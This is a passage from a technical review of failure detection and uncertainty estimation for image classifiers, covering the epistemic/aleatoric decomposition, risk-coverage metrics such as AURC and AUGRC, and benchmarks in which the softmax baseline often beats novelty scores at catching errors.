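Measuring epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately would show whether to collect more examples or look for missing information. Most large tests suggest that the standard split does not separate them. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied it to 12 methods on ImageNet. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, so an input that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Some correlation is real, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. *Measuring Orthogonality* likewise found that neither the entropy split nor a rival method separated the two.

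Part of the problem is that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose the averaged prediction is 95% for one class and 5% for another, which gives a total uncertainty of 0.29 bits. With two members, the epistemic share is at most 18%, reached when one member gives 100/0 and the other 90/10. With ten members, nine can give 100/0 and one 50/50, which raises the maximum to 65%. Larger networks tend to be more confident, which pushes more predictions into this restricted range. In the paper's experiments, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks, and the aleatoric estimate was often better than the epistemic one at detecting unfamiliar classes.

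Whether uncertainty is labeled epistemic or aleatoric also depends on how a system uses the ensemble. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) compares using one member chosen at random with using the average of all members. When two members are certain of opposite answers, the whole bit of uncertainty counts as epistemic if the system picks one at random, but as aleatoric if it averages them into a 50/50 prediction.

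Other results on separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty are more encouraging. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance was unrelated to disagreement between human annotators and had a correlation of only 0.15 with the softmax baseline. Two separate scores may therefore work where splitting one score fails, as with Mukhoti and colleagues' digits. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) trained a separate part of a text model to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Removing that part lowered the correlation of the aleatoric estimate with its target from 0.79 to 0.36 but did not affect the epistemic estimate. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) compared 19 combinations of methods and found that ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best.

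The most direct test used data whose true uncertainties are known. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real tables but generated the target values from known random functions with known noise. They compared the estimates of 17 methods with the true uncertainties. The rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, and the same two methods did best on both. The true uncertainties were themselves correlated at 0.42 when epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of plausible functions, so the overlap between the estimates was less excessive than earlier work had suggested. The tests covered regression but not classification.

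Wizgall and colleagues also found that OOD detection is a poor way to judge epistemic estimates. They trained methods on white wines and tested them on detecting red ones. One of the two best methods in the main test had an AUROC of 98%, but so did the plain Mahalanobis distance. When they compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, the first method's AUROC fell to 53%, although a classifier trained on both kinds of wine still reached 95%. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) similarly found that, on images with repeated human labels, methods often ranked differently on OOD detection, active learning and expected excess error.

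Even a perfect split of an ensemble's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts would miss some errors. In Wizgall and colleagues' tests, every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than it followed the expected excess error, which also includes the model's bias. Ten networks trained on the same coyotes mislabelled as wolves would all answer "wolf", and the disagreement between them would be close to zero.

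## How to score a failure detector

Because novelty and error are different targets, Jaeger and colleagues propose judging every score by how well it predicts the errors of the model it monitors, whatever the score was designed for. The proposal addresses four lines of research that all aim to catch a classifier's errors but test their methods differently. Researchers in misclassification detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation mostly test on familiar inputs, while those in OOD detection test almost entirely on new classes. Because of this division, nobody had compared ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor, three similar ways of training a network to estimate its own reliability.

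### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a monitor accepts every answer whose confidence score is at least τ and refuses the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers. If it accepts 800 of 1,000 inputs and 16 of those answers are wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%. Lowering τ raises coverage and usually raises selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

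A working system sits at one point on this curve, but a comparison of scores needs a summary of the whole curve. The usual summary is AURC, the area under it. Sort the N answers from most to least confident, and let e_j be the failure label of the j-th. Then R_i is the selective risk when the monitor accepts the i most confident answers, and AURC is its average:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} e_j, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

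Lower is better, and a score that ranks answers at random has, on average, an AURC equal to the model's error rate.

Suppose a classifier gives ten answers and two are wrong. If the two errors have the lowest confidence, the selective risk is 0 for the first eight answers the monitor accepts, then 1/9, then 2/10, for an average of about 0.03. If one error has the highest confidence and the other the lowest, the risk starts at 1, falls to 1/9 by the ninth answer, and ends at 2/10, for an average of about 0.30. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases.

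Tied scores can distort these figures. A 32-bit number cannot represent probabilities extremely close to 1, so the softmax function rounds the scores of many confident answers to exactly 1, and those answers can no longer be ranked against each other. For one large network on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues cut the softmax baseline's AURC by nearly three quarters by computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers.

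### Accepted errors as a share of all inputs

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average. It is the chance that an answer is wrong given that the monitor has accepted it, which is what a patient needs to know once a system has accepted the classification of their scan. Someone comparing methods needs the chance that an input will end in an accepted wrong answer, before anyone knows whether the monitor will accept it. Traub and colleagues call this the generalized risk. It equals the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all inputs, or selective risk times coverage. Its average is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, AUGRC:

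$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{i} e_j\right)$$

When the two errors come last, the generalized risk is 0 for the first eight values, then 0.1 and 0.2, so its average is 0.03. When one error comes first and the other last, the risk is 0.1 for the first nine values and then 0.2, so its average is 0.11. Moving one error to first place makes AURC nearly ten times as high but AUGRC less than four times as high.

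AURC and AUGRC weight an error differently depending on its confidence rank. Moving an error from rank t to rank t + 1 lowers AURC by 1/(Nt) and AUGRC by 1/N². With ten answers, moving an error from first to second place lowers AURC by 0.1, while moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by 0.011. Either move lowers AUGRC by 0.01. For large test sets, *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) writes the AURC weight as a logarithm. An error with 1% of answers above it in confidence has an AURC weight of 4.6 and an AUGRC weight of 0.99. An error in the middle of the ranking has weights of 0.7 and 0.5.

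Traub and colleagues object that AURC can improve when neither the classifier nor the ranking has. Four rankings of ten answers show the problem:

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC on failures | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 80% | 100% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1, 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 5, 6 | 80% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Suppose ten predictions are ranked from most to least confident. Errors at ranks 5 and 6 give the same accuracy and AUROC as errors at ranks 1 and 10, but about half the AURC, where lower is better. Errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 give worse accuracy, AUROC and AUGRC than errors at ranks 1 and 10, but still a better AURC.

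The same thing happened on the CIFAR-10 test images. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking than a rival method based on entropy, but the rival had the better AURC. This was because DeepGamblers gave very high confidence to a handful of its 446 errors. Those images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC had magnified faults in the test set. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

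AUGRC also has a direct interpretation. Draw two inputs at random. AUGRC is half the probability that the model is wrong on both, or wrong on exactly one and more confident about it than about the one it gets right. This gives a formula in terms of accuracy, written acc:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

The last term is what remains with a perfect ranking, so subtracting it isolates the ranking's contribution. A similar subtraction for AURC leaves a number that still depends on accuracy. (The formula gives 0.02 and 0.10 for the first two rankings in the table, because it assumes a smooth curve and the ten-answer averages move in steps.)

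The heavy weight on confident errors can be appropriate. If a hospital lets a network decide only the 10% of scans where the network is most confident, only errors among those scans matter. But the hospital should then measure the selective risk at that coverage. For a range of plausible coverages, Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC.

Both measures, in their usual form, also treat every error as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each wrong answer its own penalty L, a right answer a value of 1, and a needless refusal a penalty C. If p is the probability that the answer is right, a system should answer when p is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). With C = 2, the system needs 50% confidence to answer when L is 5 and 86% when L is 20. The paper's measure averages the resulting value over all coverages, with weights that fall linearly with rank, as AUGRC's do.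 The penalties are hard to know, and the paper estimates them from language models' comparisons of questions, partly checked against human judgments.

### When the method changes the model

AUROC on failures is a fair way to compare scores computed on the same frozen model because, by the formula above, AUGRC and AUROC rank scores in the same order when accuracy is fixed. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared several scores this way on one CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. The AUROC was 92.3% for the softmax baseline and 82.2% for the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. The test used a single network and familiar images, so it doesn't show how the scores would compare on shifted data.

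Gogulapati also chose thresholds, keeping only those with a statistical upper bound on selective risk of at most 5%. When the bound was calculated from 250 labelled images, no threshold on the distance score qualified. With 1,000 images, a threshold on softmax entropy accepted 85% of the test images, and the network was wrong on 2% of these.

Comparing methods by AUROC can mislead when a method changes the model as well as the score. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs and its confidence score has an AUROC of 80%. A new training method makes it fail on another 100 inputs that it used to get right, and gives these the lowest confidence. If the old errors still rank below 80% of the right answers on average, the AUROC rises to 90%, halfway between 80% for the old errors and 100% for the new ones, even though the number of failures has doubled. AUGRC, for which lower is better,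 rises from 0.023 to 0.036, correctly ranking the new system as worse.

Average precision, another common measure, has the same weakness. Jaeger and colleagues note that average precision for detecting errors tends to be highest at the start of training, when the network is still making many mistakes.

AUROC on failures and AURC can rank the same two methods differently, as they do for ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet is an add-on to a classifier that estimates the probability it gives to the correct class. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times with random neurons switched off and averages the outputs. The ConfidNet paper reported a higher AUROC on failures than for dropout. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but dropout had also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100 the AURC, where lower is better, was 0.067 for dropout and 0.073 for ConfidNet. On CIFAR-10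 dropout was better by only about 2%. AUGRC puts the two methods in the same order as AURC on both datasets.

### Unfamiliar inputs the model gets right

Some benchmarks score a monitor as correct when it accepts a covariate-shifted input, and others when it rejects one. Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the right choice depends on the model. They label an input "accept" if the deployed classifier gets it right and "reject" if it gets it wrong. Guérin and colleagues' out-of-model-scope setting uses the same principle. Inputs from new classes always count as "reject".

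The evidence comes from two ImageNet classifiers, a standard ResNet-50 and a version of the same network with CLIP pretraining, which uses varied images and their captions from the internet. On ImageNet-R, a collection of ImageNet objects in other visual styles, the standard network was right on 36% of images and the CLIP network on 61%. Accepting every ImageNet-R image would let through many errors, and rejecting every one would discard the CLIP network's correct answers, which are the majority. A softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images accepted 72% of the ImageNet-R images with the standard network and 92% with the CLIP network. If a detector is scored on rejecting every ImageNet-R image, the more robust network therefore looks harder to monitor, mainly because it is right more often.

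A novelty score is poorly suited to failure detection. A failure detector should assign lower risk to an unusual image that the network recognises than to an ordinary one that it misclassifies, but a novelty score ranks them the other way round. Averly and Chao identify separating these two cases as the hard part.

The model-specific label is noisy for a single input because a model may be right about an unfamiliar input by luck. A classifier that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so the label marks half of those inputs as ones to keep. This noise does little harm to a comparison over many inputs. A good confidence score will rank all the guesses near the bottom, where right and wrong ones are equally common.

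### Familiar errors in a test of new classes

The treatment of familiar errors can reverse a result. Suppose a test contains 1,000 familiar images, of which the classifier gets 80 wrong, and 200 images of new classes. Score A ranks all the new-class images as most alarming but cannot tell familiar errors from familiar right answers. Score B puts the new-class images and the familiar errors together at the top, in random order. The AUROC depends on how the test treats the 80 errors:

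| Familiar errors | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor should accept them | 100% | 96% |
| Test leaves them out | 100% | 100% |
| Monitor should reject them | 86% | 100% |

The usual OOD detection test follows the top row and penalises score B for catching real errors. Jaeger and colleagues recommend leaving out misclassified familiar images when the aim is to study new classes, but they still report AURC on the remaining images. A less accurate classifier has more familiar images removed, so new-class images make up a larger share of the test and its AURC gets worse.

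Averly and Chao count familiar images that the classifier gets wrong as inputs to reject. The standard rule sets the threshold to accept 95% of all familiar images, while theirs accepts 95% of those the classifier gets right. If the classifier gets 760 of 1,000 familiar images right, the standard rule has to accept 950 images, including at least 190 errors. Their rule has to accept only 722 of the 760 correct images, so the threshold can be stricter. With a ResNet-50, all five scores they tested accepted fewer new-class images under their rule, and the softmax baseline improved most.

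Leaving the errors out is reasonable when studying why a score misses new classes. The bottom row is the relevant one for choosing a monitor to install, because both kinds of error will occur in use.

### The mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Selective risk, like the recall of the flawless alarm, depends on how many of the inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of familiar inputs and 30% of new-class inputs. Out of 1,000 familiar inputs, it accepts 800, of which the model gets 20 wrong. If there are also 100 new-class inputs, it accepts 30 of them, all of which the model gets wrong, and the selective risk is 50/830, or 6%. With the same score and threshold but 1,000 new-class inputs, it accepts 300 of them, and the risk is 320/1,100, or 29%.

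Coverage also changes, from 75% to 55%, because the monitor correctly refuses more inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, avoid this by calculating coverage over familiar inputs only, which gives 80% in both cases. They still count accepted unfamiliar inputs as errors, so the risk still depends on the mix. In their tests of the softmax baseline on CIFAR-100, AURC was 0.20 with unfamiliar images that resemble the training data and 0.37 with images that look very different. On ImageNet the order reversed, with 0.24 and 0.10. These figures do not show how hard each kind of image is to detect, because the sets also differ in size.

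The choice of unfamiliar images can change which classifier seems more reliable. Li, Sha and colleagues compared ordinary training on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but it had a worse AURC on familiar images. They developed joint measures with separate thresholds for novelty and confidence. Ordinary training scored better on these, though not in every test. When the novelty score was the distance to the nearest training examples and the unfamiliar images looked very different from the familiar ones, CutMix had the better joint AURC, 0.31 against 0.33.

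A failure detector's score depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the test set, so a team that expects one unfamiliar input in a hundred should either test with that share or measure each group separately and weight the results to match.

### Novelty detection without a task model

A failure label requires a model that gives answers. Jaeger and colleagues exempt anomaly detection, where there may be no such model and no labels. For example, a factory might have thousands of photographs of defect-free parts and want an alarm for anything else. With no classifier to make mistakes, the task is to detect parts that look unlike the others, so AUROC with "unfamiliar" as the target is the right measure.

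Sometimes people want to detect novelty for its own sake, even when a model is running. A biologist sorting camera-trap pictures may want to see every unknown species, and engineers may want to know that a new type of camera has come into use before they decide what data to collect. In these cases, an alarm on a novel input is correct even if the model's answer is right.

These exemptions cover only a minority of the research. Most papers on OOD detection use a classifier, and their stated main purpose is to detect its errors.

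## What benchmarks found when novelty scores had to catch errors

When researchers tested how well novelty scores detect a classifier's errors, the softmax baseline usually did better. It did worse mainly on images of new classes, and not always on those.

### One score for two tasks

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the softmax baseline for detecting both errors and out-of-distribution inputs. On CIFAR-10, it separated their network's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, and CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 87% and 91%. The confidence values were poorly calibrated. A digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise, and wrong answers on CIFAR-10 averaged 80%. But right answers tended to have higher confidence, and separating them from errors with a threshold depends only on how the values rank.

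Later researchers mostly improved the detection of either unfamiliar inputs or errors. Work on unfamiliar inputs produced the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, which alters the image slightly to raise the network's confidence and then divides the logits by a large constant. ConfidNet came from work on errors.

### Six datasets and a range of shifts

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from all four lines of research in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. They trained classifiers on six main datasets: camera-trap photographs of animals, tissue slides from hospitals, broad groups of ImageNet classes, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. The classifiers were either small convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, or vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and were pretrained on ImageNet.

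The test inputs ranged from ordinary test images, through corrupted copies (15 kinds of damage at five strengths) and sub-class shift, to new classes. In sub-class shift, a known category appears in a variety missing from training. For example, a classifier that learned "ape" from some species must label another species. To create this shift in CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues grouped the 100 classes into 20 broader ones and left one original class out of each group during training.

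The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the vision transformer on CIFAR-100. Lower is better, and 14.2 means an average selective risk of 1.42%.

| Test inputs | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted copies | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Sub-class shift | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
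| New classes: house numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance lowered AURC by 8% and 13% on two of the new-class sets, but more than doubled it under sub-class shift. An unseen species of ape has unusual features, so the distance flags it, though the network may still correctly label it as an ape. The new-class results also leave out the familiar images that the network got wrong, which favours novelty scores.

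With the vision transformer, the softmax baseline beat the Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary test images of all six datasets and in all six tests with covariate shift. The Mahalanobis distance did better in most of the new-class tests, but not on the camera-trap photographs, where its AURC was 360, worse than the baseline's 267.

Methods designed to catch errors were no more dependable. DeepGamblers' own confidence score cut the small network's AURC from 10.1 to 4.1 on tissue slides from the hospitals in the training data, but raised it from 143 to 218 on slides from other hospitals. ConfidNet halved the AURC on slides from the training hospitals but more than doubled it on the camera-trap photographs. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method they tested beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures.

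In theory, measures of epistemic uncertainty should work best on new classes and measures of aleatoric uncertainty on familiar images. In the tests, expected entropy, the aleatoric measure, was generally better on familiar images, but mutual information, the epistemic one, had no matching advantage under shift.

### How rounding penalises the baseline

Rounding errors in 32-bit softmax values may explain why the baseline lost some earlier comparisons. They affected about 82% of the vision transformer's confidence values on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the baseline's AUROC for detecting the model's errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

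The rounding is large enough to change which score does best. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the baseline's AURC, again multiplied by 1,000, was 3.5 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. The Mahalanobis distance, which does not use softmax, scored 1.48, so it would beat the baseline at the usual 32-bit precision but lose to it at 64-bit. The small convolutional networks were less confident, and rounding barely affected them. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers, or dividing the logits by a constant before applying softmax, which keeps the values further from 1.

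### The same network with different scores

Zhu and colleagues compared scores on familiar images only. The table gives each score's AUROC for detecting errors by three networks trained on CIFAR-100. ReAct here is the energy score with capped activations.

| Score | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 84.9% | 88.5% | 86.2% |
| Largest logit | 77.7% | 85.6% | 79.1% |
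| Energy | 76.8% | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| ReAct | 74.9% | 85.4% | 68.1% |
| ODIN | 69.0% | 81.0% | 75.7% |

Every novelty score did worse than the baseline on every network, although Zhu and colleagues confirmed that these methods detect unfamiliar images. For ResNet-110, the average selective risk was 16.8% with ODIN, compared with 8.9% for the baseline. The gaps were smaller for the Wide ResNet, the most accurate of the three networks. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern in two networks trained on ImageNet, so it is not limited to small images.

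They attribute the loss to a conflict between the two rejection rules, one based on the chance of error and the other on density. But the size of the loss depended on the method. Outlier exposure, which changes the training, lowered ResNet-110's AUROC only from 84.9% to 83.8%, but its AURC rose by 16%, a larger loss than the AUROC suggests.

### Why better calibration did not help

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A calibrated model's confidence can still fail to identify errors. For example, a network that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot separate wrong answers from right ones.

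Common calibration methods move networks some way towards this extreme. Label smoothing trains a network to give the correct class slightly less than 100% probability. For Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUROC for errors from 90.1% to 81.4% and nearly tripled the AURC. It lowered the network's confidence in its right answers, so their confidence scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested five calibration methods on four network designs in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. On CIFAR-10, none of the methods had a higher average AUROC for errors than ordinary training on any of the four designs.

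Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data, barely changed error detection. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110's AUROC went from 85.0% to 84.7%. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) uses a simulation to show why the size of confidence values matters so little for AUROC. One simulated model's confidence equals its exact chance of being right. Another's is the same chance rescaled to between 90% and 100%. The second model is badly calibrated, with an average gap of 45 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but both have an AUROC of 82% because they rank the answers identically.

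Zhu and colleagues proposed training networks to reach flat minima, which are parameter settings where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. They reasoned that in such a network correct answers should have larger margins over the alternatives, and so higher confidence than wrong ones. The method improved error detection on familiar images and under covariate shift, and also detected new classes well.

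### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Where possible, they used the same network design and training dropout for every score, so that a change in accuracy would not be mistaken for a better score. None of the other scores consistently beat the softmax baseline, and the result was the same with two other network designs.

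TrustScore, one of two scores among the nine that measure distances between features, compares the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with the distance to the nearest example of any other class. It did well on some datasets but much worse than the baseline on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features did not separate the classes clearly. Distance in feature space predicts errors poorly where the classes are hard to tell apart, which is also where many errors occur. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but did not consistently rank their errors better.

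The baseline's AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, but at a false-alarm rate of 20% its scores still missed a large share of errors on most of them. A hospital that used such scores to decide which scans to refer to a doctor would catch some mistakes and miss many others.

### Which scores win for which inputs

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025, revised 2026) compared a wider range of scores, 22 in all, on four image datasets. They sorted the unfamiliar image collections into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images in the features of a CLIP network. They used rank tests to find the leading scores in each group, treating scores as tied when the differences between them could be due to chance.

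| Inputs to catch | Convolutional network (VGG-13) | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Softmax and other probability scores | Softmax and other probability scores |
| Near unfamiliar images | Energy, largest logit | No clear winner |
| Middle group | Class averages, decision boundaries, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far unfamiliar images | Class averages, decision boundaries, nearest neighbours | Residuals and related scores |

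Scores based on class averages or decision boundaries measure where an input's features lie relative to the known classes. Reconstruction errors and residuals measure how much of the features the main directions of variation in the training data don't capture.

Probability scores were best at catching errors on both kinds of network, while the best novelty score depended on the network and on how far the new images were from the training data. An engineer who does not know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive therefore cannot pick the best novelty score in advance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict a shortlist of scores from eight measurements of the network's features and last layer, such as how tightly each class clusters. When they fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks, the best score on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between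 always using the strongest single score and making the ideal choice. But the method did not transfer well to other designs, and on 47 ImageNet networks a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

### Testing whether an answer survives small changes

Another way to look for errors is to alter the image slightly and see whether the model's answer changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (October 2026) used six mild changes, including a 2-degree rotation, slight blur and image compression. Their consistency score is higher when more of the changes leave the predicted label the same and when the model's confidence moves less.

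The softmax baseline detected errors by 16 convolutional classifiers with an average AUROC of 87.6%, compared with 81.9% for the consistency score, 80.4% for the largest logit and 78.4% for energy. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as much computing time as the baseline, and on average it did worse than the baseline in every family of networks tested, including vision transformers.

Kalita and Singh explain the result with an inequality. Let γ be the gap between the two largest logits for the original image, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image is altered. The answer can change only if

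$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

where ‖Δ‖₂ is the length of Δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the leading logit is ahead by 5 and Δ has length 2, the right-hand side is about 2.8 and the answer must stay the same. Answers that change therefore tend to have small gaps, and those already have low softmax confidence. Consistency adds information only if wrong answers move further than right ones with the same gap. On unaltered test images they hardly did. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of only 51.5%.

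The exceptions were noise and adversarial attacks. Under noise, consistency beat the logit gap by 5 to 11 points of AUROC, because noise had made the networks much too confident. But a combined detector trained on other kinds of damage gained almost nothing on noise, so the benefit depended on having labelled examples of similar damage. The softmax baseline also failed on adversarial attacks, which are designed to raise the network's confidence in a wrong answer. At the smallest attack strength, the AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones was 83% for consistency, 72% for the Mahalanobis distance and 37% for softmax, which is worse than chance. At the largest strength, the Mahalanobis distance reached 88% and softmax fell to 2%. An attacker who also optimised for stable answers could evade the consistency score, but then changed the network's answer in fewer than one case in ten.

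In the same study, novelty scores had no clear advantage on ordinary unfamiliar images. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, softmax, energy and the Mahalanobis distance all detected house numbers with an AUROC of about 89%. For CIFAR-100 images, softmax and energy reached 85% and the Mahalanobis distance reached 80%.

### Large vision-language classifiers

CLIP can classify images without training on the task. It compares an image with a short text for each possible class and converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. It was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, so it is harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar to it than it is for a network trained on ten classes.

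The largest of these probabilities is still a strong signal of error. Researchers who study unfamiliar inputs call it maximum concept matching. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) lists it with energy and the largest logit among the out-of-distribution scores that can detect errors. *ViLU* (2025) tested it on CLIP's answers for 13 datasets, where it beat two more complex scores designed for ordinary classifiers, a result the paper attributes to CLIP's better calibration.

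The signal weakened where CLIP was often wrong. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, CLIP's accuracy was only 35.8% and the AUROC for detecting errors was 64.1%. A Bayesian method for vision-language models raised the AUROC to 74.3%. Across the 13 datasets, methods that learn from data generally did better than the plain probability, although that baseline had beaten other, more complex scores.

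Other work keeps the softmax score and changes the model. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains with artificial features, pushing them away from the features of the real classes to reduce overconfidence on doubtful images. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) also starts from the softmax baseline for CLIP.

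### Novelty alarms on familiar mistakes

Novelty scores carry some information about errors. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, found that the failures of every novelty detector they tested were concentrated on familiar images that the network had misclassified. For example, when the threshold for GODIN, a detector that learns a separate scaling of the logits for each input, accepted 95% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 15.6% of the unfamiliar images. When it accepted 95% of the misclassified CIFAR-10 images, it accepted 42.7% of the unfamiliar ones, because the misclassified images had scores much closer to those of unfamiliar images than the correctly classified images did.

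These alarms would be correct for a failure detector, and they fit Zhu and colleagues' results. The energy score's AUROC of 77% is well above chance, so errors tend to get higher novelty scores than correct answers, although softmax separates the two better.

LeVine and colleagues' own detector, AbeT, relies on this overlap. It combines the energy score with a learned scaling, and they argue that it learns to spot unfamiliar inputs from the network's mistakes during training. They trained it on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of textures. Its AUROC was 95.5% when the network classified 88% of its training images correctly. After five more passes through the training data, the network classified 98% correctly and the AUROC had fallen to 7.9%. With few mistakes left to learn from, the detector usually ranked the textures as more familiar than the digits.

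### From image benchmarks to policies

These benchmarks show that a score can detect unfamiliar images well and still rank a classifier's errors worse than the softmax baseline does. A robot monitor's success at detecting unfamiliar scenes is therefore not evidence that it will detect the policy's failures.

The softmax baseline's success carries over less easily to learned policies, because low confidence in an action need not mean a mistake. For example, a policy that can safely pass a tree on either side may have low confidence in both options. Many robot policies also output continuous movements and have no class probabilities, so the baseline has no direct counterpart for them.

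Image benchmarks score each picture once, but a robot's mistakes change what it sees next. If a robot drops a cup, the camera images that follow may look unlike any successful demonstration. A novelty score could then detect the failure even if it gave no warning of the mistake that caused it. Novelty scores might therefore do better on rollouts than on single images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that their rankings may not hold for changes that unfold over time or depend on the task.

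## Combining a novelty score with a confidence score

The softmax baseline is usually better than novelty scores at catching errors on known classes, but novelty scores sometimes do better at catching inputs from new classes, so it makes sense to try using both. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe the joint task, in which the system should accept only correct answers on known classes and refuse both wrong answers on those classes and inputs from new ones.

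Under this definition, a better novelty detector can be a worse monitor. Xia and Bouganis trained a network on 200 ImageNet classes and found that the energy score separated familiar images from photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals better than softmax did. The improvement came from familiar images that the network misclassified. The energy score placed these closer to the correctly classified images, which made the errors harder to detect, and it separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones no better than softmax did.

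### The joint loss

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, give each kind of mistake its own cost:

$$L = (1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{wrong, accepted}) + c_{\text{in}}\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{refused}) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted})$$

P_in is a probability over familiar inputs, and P_out is a probability over new-class inputs. The constants depend on how bad each mistake is and how common unfamiliar inputs are.

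The best decision follows from comparing two costs at each input x. Refusing costs c_in p(x|in). Answering with the most probable class costs (1 − c_in − c_out) p(x|in) times the chance of error, plus c_out p(x|out). Dividing both by p(x|in) shows that the system should refuse when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Big(1-\max_k P(k \mid x)\Big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in})} > c_{\text{in}}$$

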